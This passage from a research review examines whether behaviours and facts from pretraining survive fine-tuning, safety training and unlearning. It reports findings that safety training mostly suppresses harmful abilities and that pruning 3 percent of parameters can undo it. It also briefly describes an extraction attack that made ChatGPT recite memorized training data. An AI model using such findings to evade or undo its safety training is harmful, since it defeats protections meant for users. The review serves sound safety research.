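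The effect also worked in the other direction. Huang and colleagues trained models on narrow data that causes broad misbehavior, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. A few steps of training on harmless replies then removed most of the misbehavior. This result is encouraging for correcting faults acquired during fine-tuning, but it offers little evidence about faults from pretraining, where the model returns to a starting level that already includes the fault.

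In their theory, two forces act on the share of aligned replies during SFT. One comes from the new training data. The other, the rebound force, depends on the model's current output. In the simplest case, with one-token replies that don't influence one another, the rebound force is

−*a* × Σ*q*ᵢ² + *b* × Σ*r*ⱼ²

Here *a* is the total probability of aligned replies and *b* is that of misaligned ones. Each *q*ᵢ is the probability of one aligned reply, given that the reply is aligned, and each *r*ⱼ is the equivalent for a misaligned reply. A sum of squares is 1 if one reply has all the probability and 0.05 if 20 replies share it equally. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of the time and otherwise gives one of 100 equally likely misaligned replies. If it always refuses in the same words, the force is −0.95. If it has 20 equally likely refusals, the force is about −0.05, roughly 20 times weaker.

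This formula does not depend on the size of the pretraining data, but on how narrow the model's replies are, which depends partly on how varied the safety data is. Huang and colleagues tested this with four safety datasets, ranging from one fixed refusal to replies in many styles. Models trained on the narrower datasets reached lower safety scores. Even when compared with the other models at equal scores, they lost their safety faster when fine-tuned on either unsafe data or the harmless Alpaca data. The forces in the theory are too complex to measure in a large model, so the experiments only show that the models' behavior fits the theory. The theory also assumes small amounts of fine-tuning and does not cover what happens during pretraining.

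Another result is hard to reconcile with the spring analogy. After the reverse training, Huang and colleagues selected models whose behavior scores matched the original score and measured the probability these models assigned to the first-stage data. In one run on the safety data, the average log-probability per token was −1.37 for the base model and −1.04 for the model with the longest first stage. The models therefore kept traces of the first-stage training even though their behavior scores had returned to the original level. Models with a longer first stage also relearned the behavior faster than those with a shorter one. As Huang and colleagues point out, a pull toward the pretraining distribution does not by itself explain traces that depend on a model's training history.

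### More pretraining can make a model more fragile

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining made a model more likely to lose what it had learned in pretraining when it was fine-tuned, although the theory predicts that more pretraining data should protect that learning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute, on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, choosing the best learning rate (the size of each update) for each checkpoint.

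Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on an instruction-following test than the model pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on a set of science questions. Overall, it did no better than a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

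To find the mechanism, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then disturbed them by either adding random noise to the parameters or fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Both disturbances made models worse at predicting pretraining text, and the loss was larger in models pretrained on more tokens, an effect the team calls progressive sensitivity. In terms of the spring law, the same disturbance moved a model further from its pretraining data when there was more of that data, whereas a stiffer spring would have moved less.

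They also proved that this happens in a simple linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Each new feature improves the predictions but also adds something that noise can damage. Once the remaining features are weak enough, the damage from noise exceeds the benefit of learning them, and more pretraining makes the network perform worse once noise is added. Limiting how far fine-tuning can move the network postpones this point but makes the network learn the new task less well.

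Progressive sensitivity could also explain the TinyLlama result. If models with more pretraining react more strongly to any update, a few hundred negative examples will change them faster, even if nothing pulls them toward the pretraining distribution. But safety training should then change them faster too, so an unwanted behavior would take little training to correct and then rebound strongly, as with Model B in the invented example. This is an extrapolation, because Springer and colleagues measured general ability, not whether an unwanted behavior came back.

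### Data volume or learning rate

The learning rate usually falls during pretraining, so a later checkpoint differs from an earlier one in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the OLMo checkpoints. The TinyLlama checkpoints also come from a single run and probably have the same problem.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the effect to the falling learning rate. They estimated the sharpness of checkpoints from five models. Sharpness is how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly. Two of the models, SmolLM3 and Apertus, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and a falling one at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat through the constant phase, even as they trained on more tokens, and rose steeply when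 the learning rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, the loss of ability after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues say this evidence is correlational.

A more direct test is to train models on the same data with different learning rate schedules. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The models with a constant learning rate were worse at predicting text before fine-tuning, but afterward they beat the best models with a falling rate by an average of 0.3 points at the smaller size and 1.1 points at the larger. For a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, the lead was 0.7 points. The gains are small, but in the smaller models a falling rate left sharpness two to three times higher on the same data.

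The number of tokens may still matter. In the small models that Springer and colleagues pretrained from scratch, the learning rate always fell to zero, and sensitivity increased with more data. But a longer run of this kind also includes more updates at low learning rates, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, also found that sensitivity increased with more data under the standard training method, in models of 20 to 150 million parameters. They explain this by approximating the damage to a model's predictions as half the squared distance that fine-tuning moves the parameters, multiplied by the curvature of the loss in that direction. Some training methods reduce this curvature, which is a measure of sharpness. One of them, sharpness-aware minimization, computes each update from a point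 slightly uphill of the current parameters, which favors regions where the loss stays low all around. It reduced forgetting by 80 percent when the team fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on computer code, and its advantage over the standard method grew with the amount of pretraining data.

Watts and colleagues then took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and trained two copies of it on another 50 billion, one with the standard method and the other with the sharpness-aware method. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the sharpness-aware copy had lost 31 percent less of its general ability. Both copies had trained on the same amount of data, so dataset size cannot explain the difference.

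## Why behavior learned early can survive later training

How a network stores each behavior could explain why one outlasts another in the same model. Dataset size and sharpness cannot explain this because they describe the model as a whole. During pretraining, a model may develop parameters that serve one subject or habit and little else, and later training on other subjects would not change them. If the model first learns a behavior in post-training, it may have to adjust parameters it also uses for everything else, and the next round of training can change them again.

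Feng and colleagues varied when a model first trained on a subject, then measured how much of it the model later forgot.

### The three-stage experiment

The team pretrained small models on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then post-trained each model on a narrower dataset, either MusicPile (texts about music) or FLAN (instructions with answers), until it stopped improving. The final stage was benign fine-tuning on either ChemPile (chemistry text) or whichever of MusicPile and FLAN they had not yet used for that model.

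The main variable was the mixing fraction λ, the share of the post-training dataset that the team also put into pretraining. The model had no music data in pretraining when λ was 0 and went through the whole music dataset once when λ was 1. The team tried values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. Pretraining ran for about 10 billion tokens, so when music was included, it made up between less than 0.1 percent and about 3 percent of the pretraining data.

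Feng and colleagues mostly used models with 135 million parameters and repeated part of the work with 1-billion-parameter models. Models this small score close to chance on test questions, so the team instead measured the loss on text held out from each dataset. The immediate loss is the loss on music right after post-training, and the retained loss is the loss on music after the final fine-tuning.

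### Equal models that later diverge

The mixing fraction made almost no difference to the immediate loss. But after fine-tuning on 200 million tokens of chemistry, the models with more early exposure predicted music better at all three dataset sizes.

*Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), an undergraduate thesis on the same experiments, plots these losses on a scale from about 1.4 to 2.2. That range also includes the differences between the three datasets, so early exposure must reduce the loss by well under one unit. A reduction of 0.1 means that the model gives a typical token about 10 percent more probability. Nobody knows how such a reduction would affect the rate of a behavior such as refusing.

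In this experiment, the models with early exposure also trained on more music in total. To separate timing from quantity, the team ran a second version in which every model went through the music dataset exactly once, with a fraction λ in pretraining and the rest in post-training. Moving music into pretraining made the immediate loss worse, because less was left for post-training. But it improved the retained loss, so timing mattered even when the number of exposures was the same.

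Feng and colleagues conclude that splitting the data between pretraining and post-training gives the best retention. But they also write that the retained loss kept improving as the share of data in pretraining rose, which would make putting all of it there the best choice. In *Resistance to Forgetting*, a progress report on preliminary runs, Feng found that models with all their music data in pretraining forgot little but had learned the subject less well. A split may therefore give the best balance between learning and retention, but the ideal proportions are uncertain. There is better evidence that putting some of the data into pretraining beats saving all of it for post-training.

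### How general the effect is

The team tested whether better post-training settings could close the gap. They varied the learning rate, batch size and other settings, then compared the best combinations of old and new skills that each kind of pretraining allowed. In models with 135 million parameters, early exposure improved these combinations for all four sequences of datasets.

Results for the larger models were more mixed. Early exposure to music texts still improved retention, whether the models were later trained on chemistry or on instructions. Early exposure also improved retention of Tulu 3, a modern instruction dataset that includes some safety examples. It brought no noticeable gain for FLAN when chemistry training followed. FLAN mainly teaches a way of responding, so it resembles safety training more than the music texts do. The evidence that early exposure helps preserve behaviors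 is therefore weaker than the evidence that it helps preserve subject knowledge.

Other training methods besides early exposure can also make learning last. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved retention in the 1-billion-parameter models even without early exposure. Replay, which mixes some web text into post-training, had little effect on its own at that size. Combining early exposure, dropout and replay gave the best results. The sharpness-aware training that Watts and colleagues tested also reduces forgetting, without changing the data.

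Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, reports a related benefit for chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. When material on one of these subjects made up 1 to 5 percent of the pretraining data, models reached a lower loss on that subject after fine-tuning and kept more of their general knowledge. Replay did not make up for a lack of early exposure.

### Features in a two-layer network

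To explain their results, Feng and colleagues analyze a network that multiplies its input by one matrix and then another. A feature is a direction in the input that the network can learn to pass on, and its strength is how strongly the network passes it on. They divide features into three kinds.

| Feature | Web text | Music | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Active | Active, same target strength | Active, same target strength |
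| Inconsistent | Active | Active, different target strength | Active, different target strength |
| Specialized | Inactive | Active, target strength β | Inactive |

The strength *s* of a feature is the product of two parameters, one in each layer. If the two are equal, gradient descent changes *s* at a rate proportional to

*v* × *s* × (*a* − *s*)

where *a* is the target strength and *v* is how much the current data activates the feature. This is a one-feature version of the equations that Feng and colleagues use, and it is enough to follow their argument through the three stages.

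At the start of pretraining, every *s* is close to zero, so the rate is roughly *v* × *a* × *s*, and the feature grows exponentially. The network learns features with a large *v* × *a* first, and features whose *v* × *a* is below a certain threshold are still close to zero when pretraining ends. Web text never activates the specialized music features, so their *v* is zero and they don't grow. If a share α of the pretraining data is about music, *v* × *a* becomes αβ, so a small share can be enough if the feature's strength, β, is large. If the threshold is 0.05, for example, a feature with a strength of 4 passes it when music makes up 2 percent of the data, because 0.02 × 4 is 0.08, while a feature with a strength of 1 would need more than 5 percent.

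Post-training on music activates the specialized features, but if *s* is exactly zero, the product is zero and the feature stays absent no matter how long training lasts. The network can then improve on music only by changing the inconsistent features, which it also uses for web text. A network with early exposure to music already has the specialized features and can strengthen them instead.

Fine-tuning on chemistry doesn't change the specialized features, because *v* is zero again. But it activates the inconsistent features and moves them toward new targets, so the network that stored its musical knowledge in those features loses it, while the network with specialized features keeps it.

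In a real network, pretraining may leave a feature near zero rather than exactly at zero, and that feature could still grow during a long post-training stage. The formal proof also relies on two assumptions that contradict each other. The first is that the specialized features, which have strength αβ in the mixed data, are stronger there than the inconsistent ones. The second is that the inconsistent features have strength above 2β in the music data, which puts them above 2αβ in the mixture. The proof seems to work without the second assumption, and the argument above does not need it. Feng describes the theory as an illustration of a mechanism, not a proof about modern language models.

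Feng and colleagues tested whether early familiarity predicts retention in a larger language model, though they did not look for specialized features inside their language models. They used OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute, which has public base and SFT versions. They fine-tuned the SFT version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 examples from its own SFT data. They used the base model's loss on each example to estimate how familiar the material was after pretraining. Among examples that the SFT version predicted equally well before the chemistry training, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones.

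This fits the specialized-feature theory, but a simpler explanation is that later training moves the model part of the way back to its pretrained state, as the theory of elasticity predicts. Suppose two examples both have a loss of 1.0 after SFT, but in the base model the familiar one had a loss of 1.1 and the unfamiliar one 1.4. If chemistry training undoes a quarter of SFT's reduction in loss, the losses rise by 0.025 and 0.1, a fourfold difference without any separate storage. The same could be true of the small models, since music in pretraining presumably lowers the loss from which post-training starts. On either explanation, what the model learned in pretraining survives better, but only the specialized-feature theory implies that the network stores it separately.

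### Training aimed at the behavior

These results are about what survives unrelated training. Training on chemistry text doesn't penalize a model for predicting music well. But safety training presents harmful requests and penalizes harmful replies, so it activates the features that produce those replies.

Feng and colleagues do not analyze this case, but the equation above covers it. With a target of zero, the rate of change becomes −*v* × *s*², so a strong feature shrinks faster than a weak one. Reducing a feature from 4 to 0.1 takes only about 8 percent more training than reducing it from 1 to 0.1. In this simple network, the early strength of a behavior barely affects how much training it takes to correct it.

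The feature never quite reaches zero, so it can rebound quickly if later training favors it again. With a target of 4, it grows from 0.1 to 2 in about a quarter of the time it would need from one millionth. If large networks behave like this toy model, which they may not, a network that once learned a behavior would relearn it much faster than one that never had it, even if the behavior was rare in both after safety training.

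Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, ran an experiment in which the second stage did target the behavior. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) on invented sentences about people, with rules such as "anyone named Bob is a builder" that some of the sentences broke. The share of rule-breaking sentences stayed at 40 percent throughout pretraining for one group of models and rose from 5 to 80 percent for the other, so total exposure was nearly the same. The team then fine-tuned all the models on sentences that followed the rules.

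When the models wrote freely, both groups almost never broke a rule. The team then used prompts that triggered a particular rule and stopped just before the word that the rule determined. At the end of pretraining, the two groups gave similar probabilities to rule-breaking words on these prompts. After fine-tuning, the group with the constant mixture gave those words more probability than the other group did. So the order of earlier data can change how models respond to the same corrective training, even when their exposure and starting probabilities are similar. Surprisingly, the models that responded better had trained mostly on rule-breaking sentences just before the correction.

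A second experiment with an even simpler task suggests a cause. The models had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, inferring which one from four examples. Some trained on an equal mixture of the two tasks from the beginning. Others started with 90 percent of one task and moved gradually to an equal mixture. The team then trained the models to refuse one of the tasks. Models that had trained on the equal mixture from the beginning often refused the other task too, while those that had learned the tasks one after the other mostly did not.

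To see how the models stored the tasks, Bruijns and colleagues disabled the attention block in the second layer, a component that moves information between positions in the text. In models trained on the equal mixture, accuracy fell to 52 percent on copying the first symbol and 43 percent on copying the last. In the others, accuracy on the first symbol fell to 2 percent, but on the last it stayed at 99 percent. These models had evidently learned to do the two tasks with largely separate parts of the network. (Only 22 of the 100 models trained on the equal mixture learned both tasks well, and the main comparison uses only those.)

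In the theory of Feng and colleagues, separate storage protects a behavior from training on other subjects. In experiments by Bruijns and colleagues, it lets training change one behavior without disturbing another. An unwanted behavior with its own features could therefore survive unrelated training but be easy to correct with training aimed at it. This could also help explain why adding toxic text to pretraining made toxicity easier to reduce in some experiments. Bruijns and colleagues do not know how far their results extend to larger models, which learn many tasks at once.

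### Suppression inside the network

A behavior that safety training has only suppressed can return, so it matters what happens to the features that produce it. In the classic study, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used a tool that converts a short program directly into a transformer's parameters, so they knew exactly what the network could do before fine-tuning. They also trained small models on strings from an artificial grammar.

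In one task, Jain and colleagues took a network that could already count how often one letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count another letter. In some of the fine-tuning examples, the two counts differed by the same number. A network can solve these examples by keeping its old counting method and adding the difference at the end. The researchers call such a small addition a "wrapper".

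Three tests indicated that the original ability was still there after fine-tuning. Removing a few parameters or neurons could bring it back. A simple linear classifier could read the old answer from the network's internal activity, even when the network gave the new answer. Further training on some of the pretraining data restored the ability within a few steps. Models trained on simple children's stories behaved similarly. The team concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes a network's underlying abilities, and that a customer could remove a safety wrapper by accident.

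*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied the question in ordinary language, using DPO to train a model against toxic text. According to the paper, DPO mainly makes a small number of "toxic neurons" less active. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal representation, scaled by how active the neuron is, and the toxic neurons' vectors make insults and obscenities more likely.

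Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that changes in toxic neurons explain only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. They trained four models with DPO and identified the 256 neurons in each that were most closely aligned with toxicity. Then they took each model from before DPO and set only those neurons to their average activity after DPO. If these neurons explained the whole effect, this should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did. The table gives the toxicity of replies to 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

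| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Changing the toxic neurons produced between 2.5 and 24 percent of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from slight shifts across the whole network. A little over half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved toward it, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved away into four groups, by whether their vectors pointed toward or against toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Changing all four groups together came close to the effect of DPO in two models and exceeded it in the other two.

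This corrects the account of where the change happens, but the change still looks like suppression. The neurons' vectors pointed in almost exactly the same directions before and after DPO, so the model still had the components that could produce toxic text. Adjusting the neurons' activity directly, without changing any parameters, reduced toxicity more than DPO did.

Yang and colleagues describe two other findings from 2024 that suggest safety training makes limited changes to a model. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If so, a reply that begins with agreement may continue much as the base model would have continued it. Wei and colleagues found that removing a carefully chosen 3 percent of a model's parameters can undo its safety training.

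More recent work supports the idea of suppression but suggests that fine-tuning may not simply add a wrapper on top. In the copying experiment, Bruijns and colleagues traced how the models produced refusals after fine-tuning. The refusals depended on the same components that had carried out the task before, so fine-tuning had reused those components instead of adding a separate filter at the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of interpretability research, still cites the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a suppressive wrapper over abilities that remain in the model.

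Gentler training may leave more of what a model learned early intact. Jain and colleagues studied fine-tuning with learning rates often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining, and Yang and colleagues suggest that DPO changes the parameters so little because it penalizes drift from the starting model. If so, settings that preserve useful abilities would also preserve the sources of unwanted behavior.

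## How repetition affects memorization and unlearning

Studies of memorized text and facts provide the most direct evidence on whether material that appears often in pretraining is harder to train away, because repeated sentences and facts are much easier to count than examples of a behavior such as flattery.

### How memorization grows with repetition

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a passage extractable with *k* tokens of context if a model reproduces it exactly when given the *k* tokens that precede it in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, which means choosing the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is" followed by a number, and the model completes those four words with the same number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

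The team tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from their own training data. They sorted the passages by how many copies the data contained, gave a model the beginning of each one, and checked whether it produced exactly the next 50 tokens, or about 25 words. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies. The share of passages they reproduced rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, up to about 900 copies. With this trend, going from 5 copies to 50 adds as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500.

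The share of passages reproduced also rose with model size, by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. With longer prompts, the largest model's share rose from 33 percent at 50 tokens of context to 65 percent at 450. The sample deliberately included a lot of repeated text, so these are not rates for the whole training set. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a GPT-2 model trained on different data. It completed about 6 percent of the passages correctly, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's matches came from memory rather than good guessing.

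Repetition might still not be the cause, because sentences that appear often may also be simpler or use more common words, and *Memory Dial* (2026) found such sentences easier to memorize. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues addressed this by assigning the number of copies at random. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into web text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times each, then pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on it. More copies still produced stronger memorization, and a single copy raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on some of the test questions.

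Corpus size also affected memorization. With the same number of copies of a passage, models pretrained on 500 billion tokens memorized it less strongly than models pretrained on 100 billion, so memorization depends more on a passage's share of the data than on the number of copies. This is true even if a larger pretraining dataset makes the model as a whole harder to change.

Wei and colleagues found that memory of passages inserted only in the first quarter of pretraining had faded by the end, while passages inserted only in the last quarter were remembered more strongly than those spread throughout. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, music texts from pretraining had a lasting effect. But only 200 million tokens of chemistry followed post-training in those experiments, whereas 75 billion tokens of other text followed the first quarter of pretraining in Wei and colleagues'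 work. Early learning can evidently fade if training continues for long enough without repeating the material.

Models also forget a fact faster when they learned it from identical text than from paraphrases, according to Chang and colleagues (2024), as cited in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026). Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that, at high levels of repetition, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded biographies recalled personal details from a name alone better than a model trained on exact copies.

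### What a single attempt misses

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, but chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and people can ask again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage for which greedy decoding copied the first 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was the model's second choice, so the greedy answer diverged from the passage there and counted as a failure. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the entire passage.

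If *q* is the chance that one attempt reproduces a passage, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a model has a 16.2 percent chance of producing a text on each attempt, four attempts give it a better than even chance of producing the text at least once. Hayes and colleagues applied this calculation to 10,000 emails in the training data of the Pythia models, a set of open research models. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced 1.3 percent of the emails with greedy decoding and up to 9 percent with enough attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3 and 16 percent. As a check, the team measured how often the smaller model would produce emails that were not in its training data. The rate stayed below 1 percent, even when they counted any email with a 10 percent chance of appearing over a huge number of attempts.

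The gap between the two measures grew with repetition, so a test with one attempt underestimates memorization most for the text the model trained on most often. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the same method could measure the risk of harmful outputs. A residual rate also underestimates this risk if testers collect only the model's most probable reply to each prompt. A harmful reply with a probability of 1 percent would hardly ever be the most probable one, but it has an even chance of appearing at least once in 69 samples.

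Memorized text also survives the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied ChatGPT, which hardly ever recited its training data in normal use. They found an attack that made it recite this data about 150 times more often, and for about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some with personal details. Post-training had suppressed recitation in normal use but left a large amount of memorized text in place, which ordinary testing would not have revealed.

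### Unlearning invented biographies

Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget particular material while keeping everything else. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) asked whether unlearning works less well on material that appeared often in pretraining.

The researchers invented 10,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, covering birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They also wrote six questions about each person. Half of the people formed a "retain" group, whose facts the model was supposed to keep. The researchers split the rest into three groups of nearly equal size. The high-count group's biographies appeared ten times as often as everyone else's, with the same facts reworded each time. The low-count group's biographies appeared at the normal rate. The third group was used to measure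 side effects.

Krishnan and colleagues then pretrained four GPT-2 models, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, on all the biographies but only the retain group's questions, from which the models learned how to answer questions in general. After pretraining, the models could complete biographies almost perfectly and answer about 80 percent of the questions about people in the other groups. Pretraining went through the data 100 times, so even a low-count biography appeared roughly 100 times or more, which means the experiment compares frequent facts with very frequent ones.

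For unlearning, the team used only questions and answers, and tried three methods:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and makes the correct answer less probable.
- SimNPO is a variant of DPO that has a reply to avoid but no preferred reply.
- Refusal training teaches the model to answer "I don't know."

Each method also trained the model normally on the retain group's questions, to protect the facts it should keep. Krishnan and colleagues unlearned the high-count group in one copy of a model and the low-count group in another. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer matches the correct wording on a scale from 0 to 1.

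With gradient ascent on the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20 percent for both groups, at about the same pace. But when the models continued the beginning of a biography, the copy that had unlearned the high-count group still gave the correct employer much more often. Its accuracy was about 20 points higher than that of the copy that had unlearned the low-count group, a difference that testing only the questions would have missed. Results were similar for the other facts, the other model sizes, and SimNPO.

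Refusal training was the exception. The models learned to answer "I don't know," but they could still recall the facts when completing biographies, however often those facts had appeared in pretraining. Their accuracy on that task never fell below 98 percent for either group. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models just memorized the new sentence, which had never appeared in pretraining.

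The mismatch grew with model size. With gradient ascent, larger models stopped answering the questions but kept more of the biographies. The training also affected people in the untouched group. In the smallest model, question answering about them fell by 25 percent, while completion of their biographies fell by only 10 percent, so the model apparently lost much of its skill at answering questions rather than the facts themselves.

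### Frequency or starting strength

The high-count and low-count groups had nearly the same accuracy before unlearning, but both scores were close to the maximum, so they can't establish that the facts started out equally probable and responded differently because of their history. If a model gives the right employer a probability of 99 percent for one person and 99.99 percent for another, it will complete both biographies correctly, but the odds differ by a factor of about 100. Ten times as much exposure could easily produce such a difference. The frequent facts may have been harder to remove only because they started out more probable.

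The project behind *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) began with the idea that memorized sentences should resist gradient ascent, so resistance would reveal whether a sentence had been in the training data. In a test on the small model OLMo-2 1B, resistance distinguished training sentences from others no better than chance after controlling for starting loss. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.54 on a set of famous sentences and 0.40 on a smaller set. The gradient ascent lasted only about 45 steps, and the test did not compare rare training sentences with frequent ones. Still, the result gives some support to the view that only the starting probability matters.

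### Unlearning real facts

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on a version of OLMo-7B that had been through SFT. Because OLMo's pretraining data is public, they could count how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. They used three kinds of fact and divided each into rare, medium and frequent groups. The ZSRE set contains general questions, such as which company published a game. The table gives the median count.

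| Facts | Rare group | Frequent group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries and territories | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| General questions (ZSRE) | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

The researchers made the model unlearn either the rare or the frequent facts, and used the medium group to protect its other knowledge. They then tested it with reworded questions, and measured the probability it gave to "True" when shown a question with its correct answer. For the same damage to the model's other abilities, performance on reworded questions declined less for frequent facts than for rare ones. When performance on frequent facts did decline, the model still recognized the correct answers, scoring 99 percent or higher on the true-or-false test.

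The direction of the effect is consistent, but the counts are only a rough guide to exposure. Shakespeare paired with "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice" is in the rare group, with 128 appearances, presumably because few people write out the full title. OLMo surely trained on far more than 128 statements that Shakespeare wrote *Othello*. The meaning of "rare" also varies between rows. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, count as rare with 44,341 appearances, more than twice the median for the frequent books.

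Famous facts differ from obscure ones in more than how often they appear. Paris appears in the training data with France, but also with the Louvre, the Seine and thousands of other things, any of which might help a model recover the connection between Paris and France. In the biographies, only the number of appearances varied, so they are better evidence about the effect of frequency alone, while the real facts are better evidence that a similar effect occurs in a full-sized model.

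Krishnan and colleagues discuss two results from 2024 that agree with their own. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* found that memorized examples are harder to unlearn in image classifiers, and Bărbulescu and Triantafillou found the same for memorized text in GPT-Neo.

### When popular facts are easier to remove

In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) found that a short round of fine-tuning can reverse the pattern. They collected 28,600 facts and estimated each fact's popularity from the number of Wikipedia language editions and sister sites that cover it. They then tried to remove either the 5 percent most popular or the 5 percent rarest facts about cities from two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One was the model as released, and the other had been through SFT on questions and answers about all the facts.

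Two of their methods were gradient ascent and NPO, which SimNPO is based on. The third, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent with normal training on facts the model should keep. The table shows ROUGE-L scores for the facts they wanted to remove, so lower is better. It also includes results from the same test on Google's Gemma-7B.

| Model and facts | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
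|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama as released, rare | 0.691 | 0.476 | 0.465 | 0.450 |
| Llama as released, popular | 0.766 | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.922 |
| Llama after SFT, rare | 0.987 | 0.350 | 0.756 | 0.428 |
| Llama after SFT, popular | 0.935 | 0.206 | 0.220 | 0.364 |
| Gemma as released, rare | 0.515 | 0.267 | 0.421 | 0.472 |
| Gemma as released, popular | 0.698 | 0.032 | 0.141 | 0.429 |
| Gemma after SFT, rare | 0.973 | 0.337 | 0.342 | 0.298 |
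| Gemma after SFT, popular | 0.994 | 0.000 | 0.965 | 0.961 |

In Llama as released, unlearning lowered the scores for rare facts but raised those for popular ones. When another language model judged the answers, accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points on popular facts and by 22 to 24 points on rare ones. The rise in scores therefore probably reflects a change in wording, and popular facts were still more resistant to unlearning.

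After SFT, the popular facts declined more than the rare ones with all three methods. Their frequency in pretraining was unchanged, and the only difference was a brief period of extra training in the same question format that the unlearning used. So pretraining exposure does not alone determine how resistant a fact will be, and Borisiuk and colleagues recommend this extra SFT as a first step toward removing popular facts. But they tested the facts only with questions. In the biography experiment, unlearning appeared to succeed on questions while the model still revealed the knowledge in another format, and the same could be true here.

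Removing popular facts also did more harm to the facts the model was supposed to keep. After gradient ascent on the fine-tuned Llama, the score for retained city facts fell from 0.990 to 0.733 when the targeted facts were popular and to 0.931 when they were rare.

At this learning rate, Gemma's results do not follow the same pattern, although Borisiuk and colleagues say they do. In Gemma as released, scores on popular facts fell further than scores on rare ones with every method. In Gemma after SFT, two of the three methods hardly changed the scores on popular facts. Some of the large drops reflected general damage to the model. When gradient ascent reduced the score on popular facts to 0.032, the score on facts that Gemma should have kept fell from 0.445 to 0.110. Popularity alone is a poor predictor of how far scores will fall, because the results depend so much on the model and the method.

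Knowledge from fine-tuning generally seems easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that in models that handle both images and text, unlearning destroyed facts from fine-tuning much faster than facts from pretraining. Many unlearning tests first teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then remove them, so they probably make unlearning look easier than it is. The same concern applies to experiments that plant a behavior in a finished model and then try to train it away.

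### How connections between facts matter

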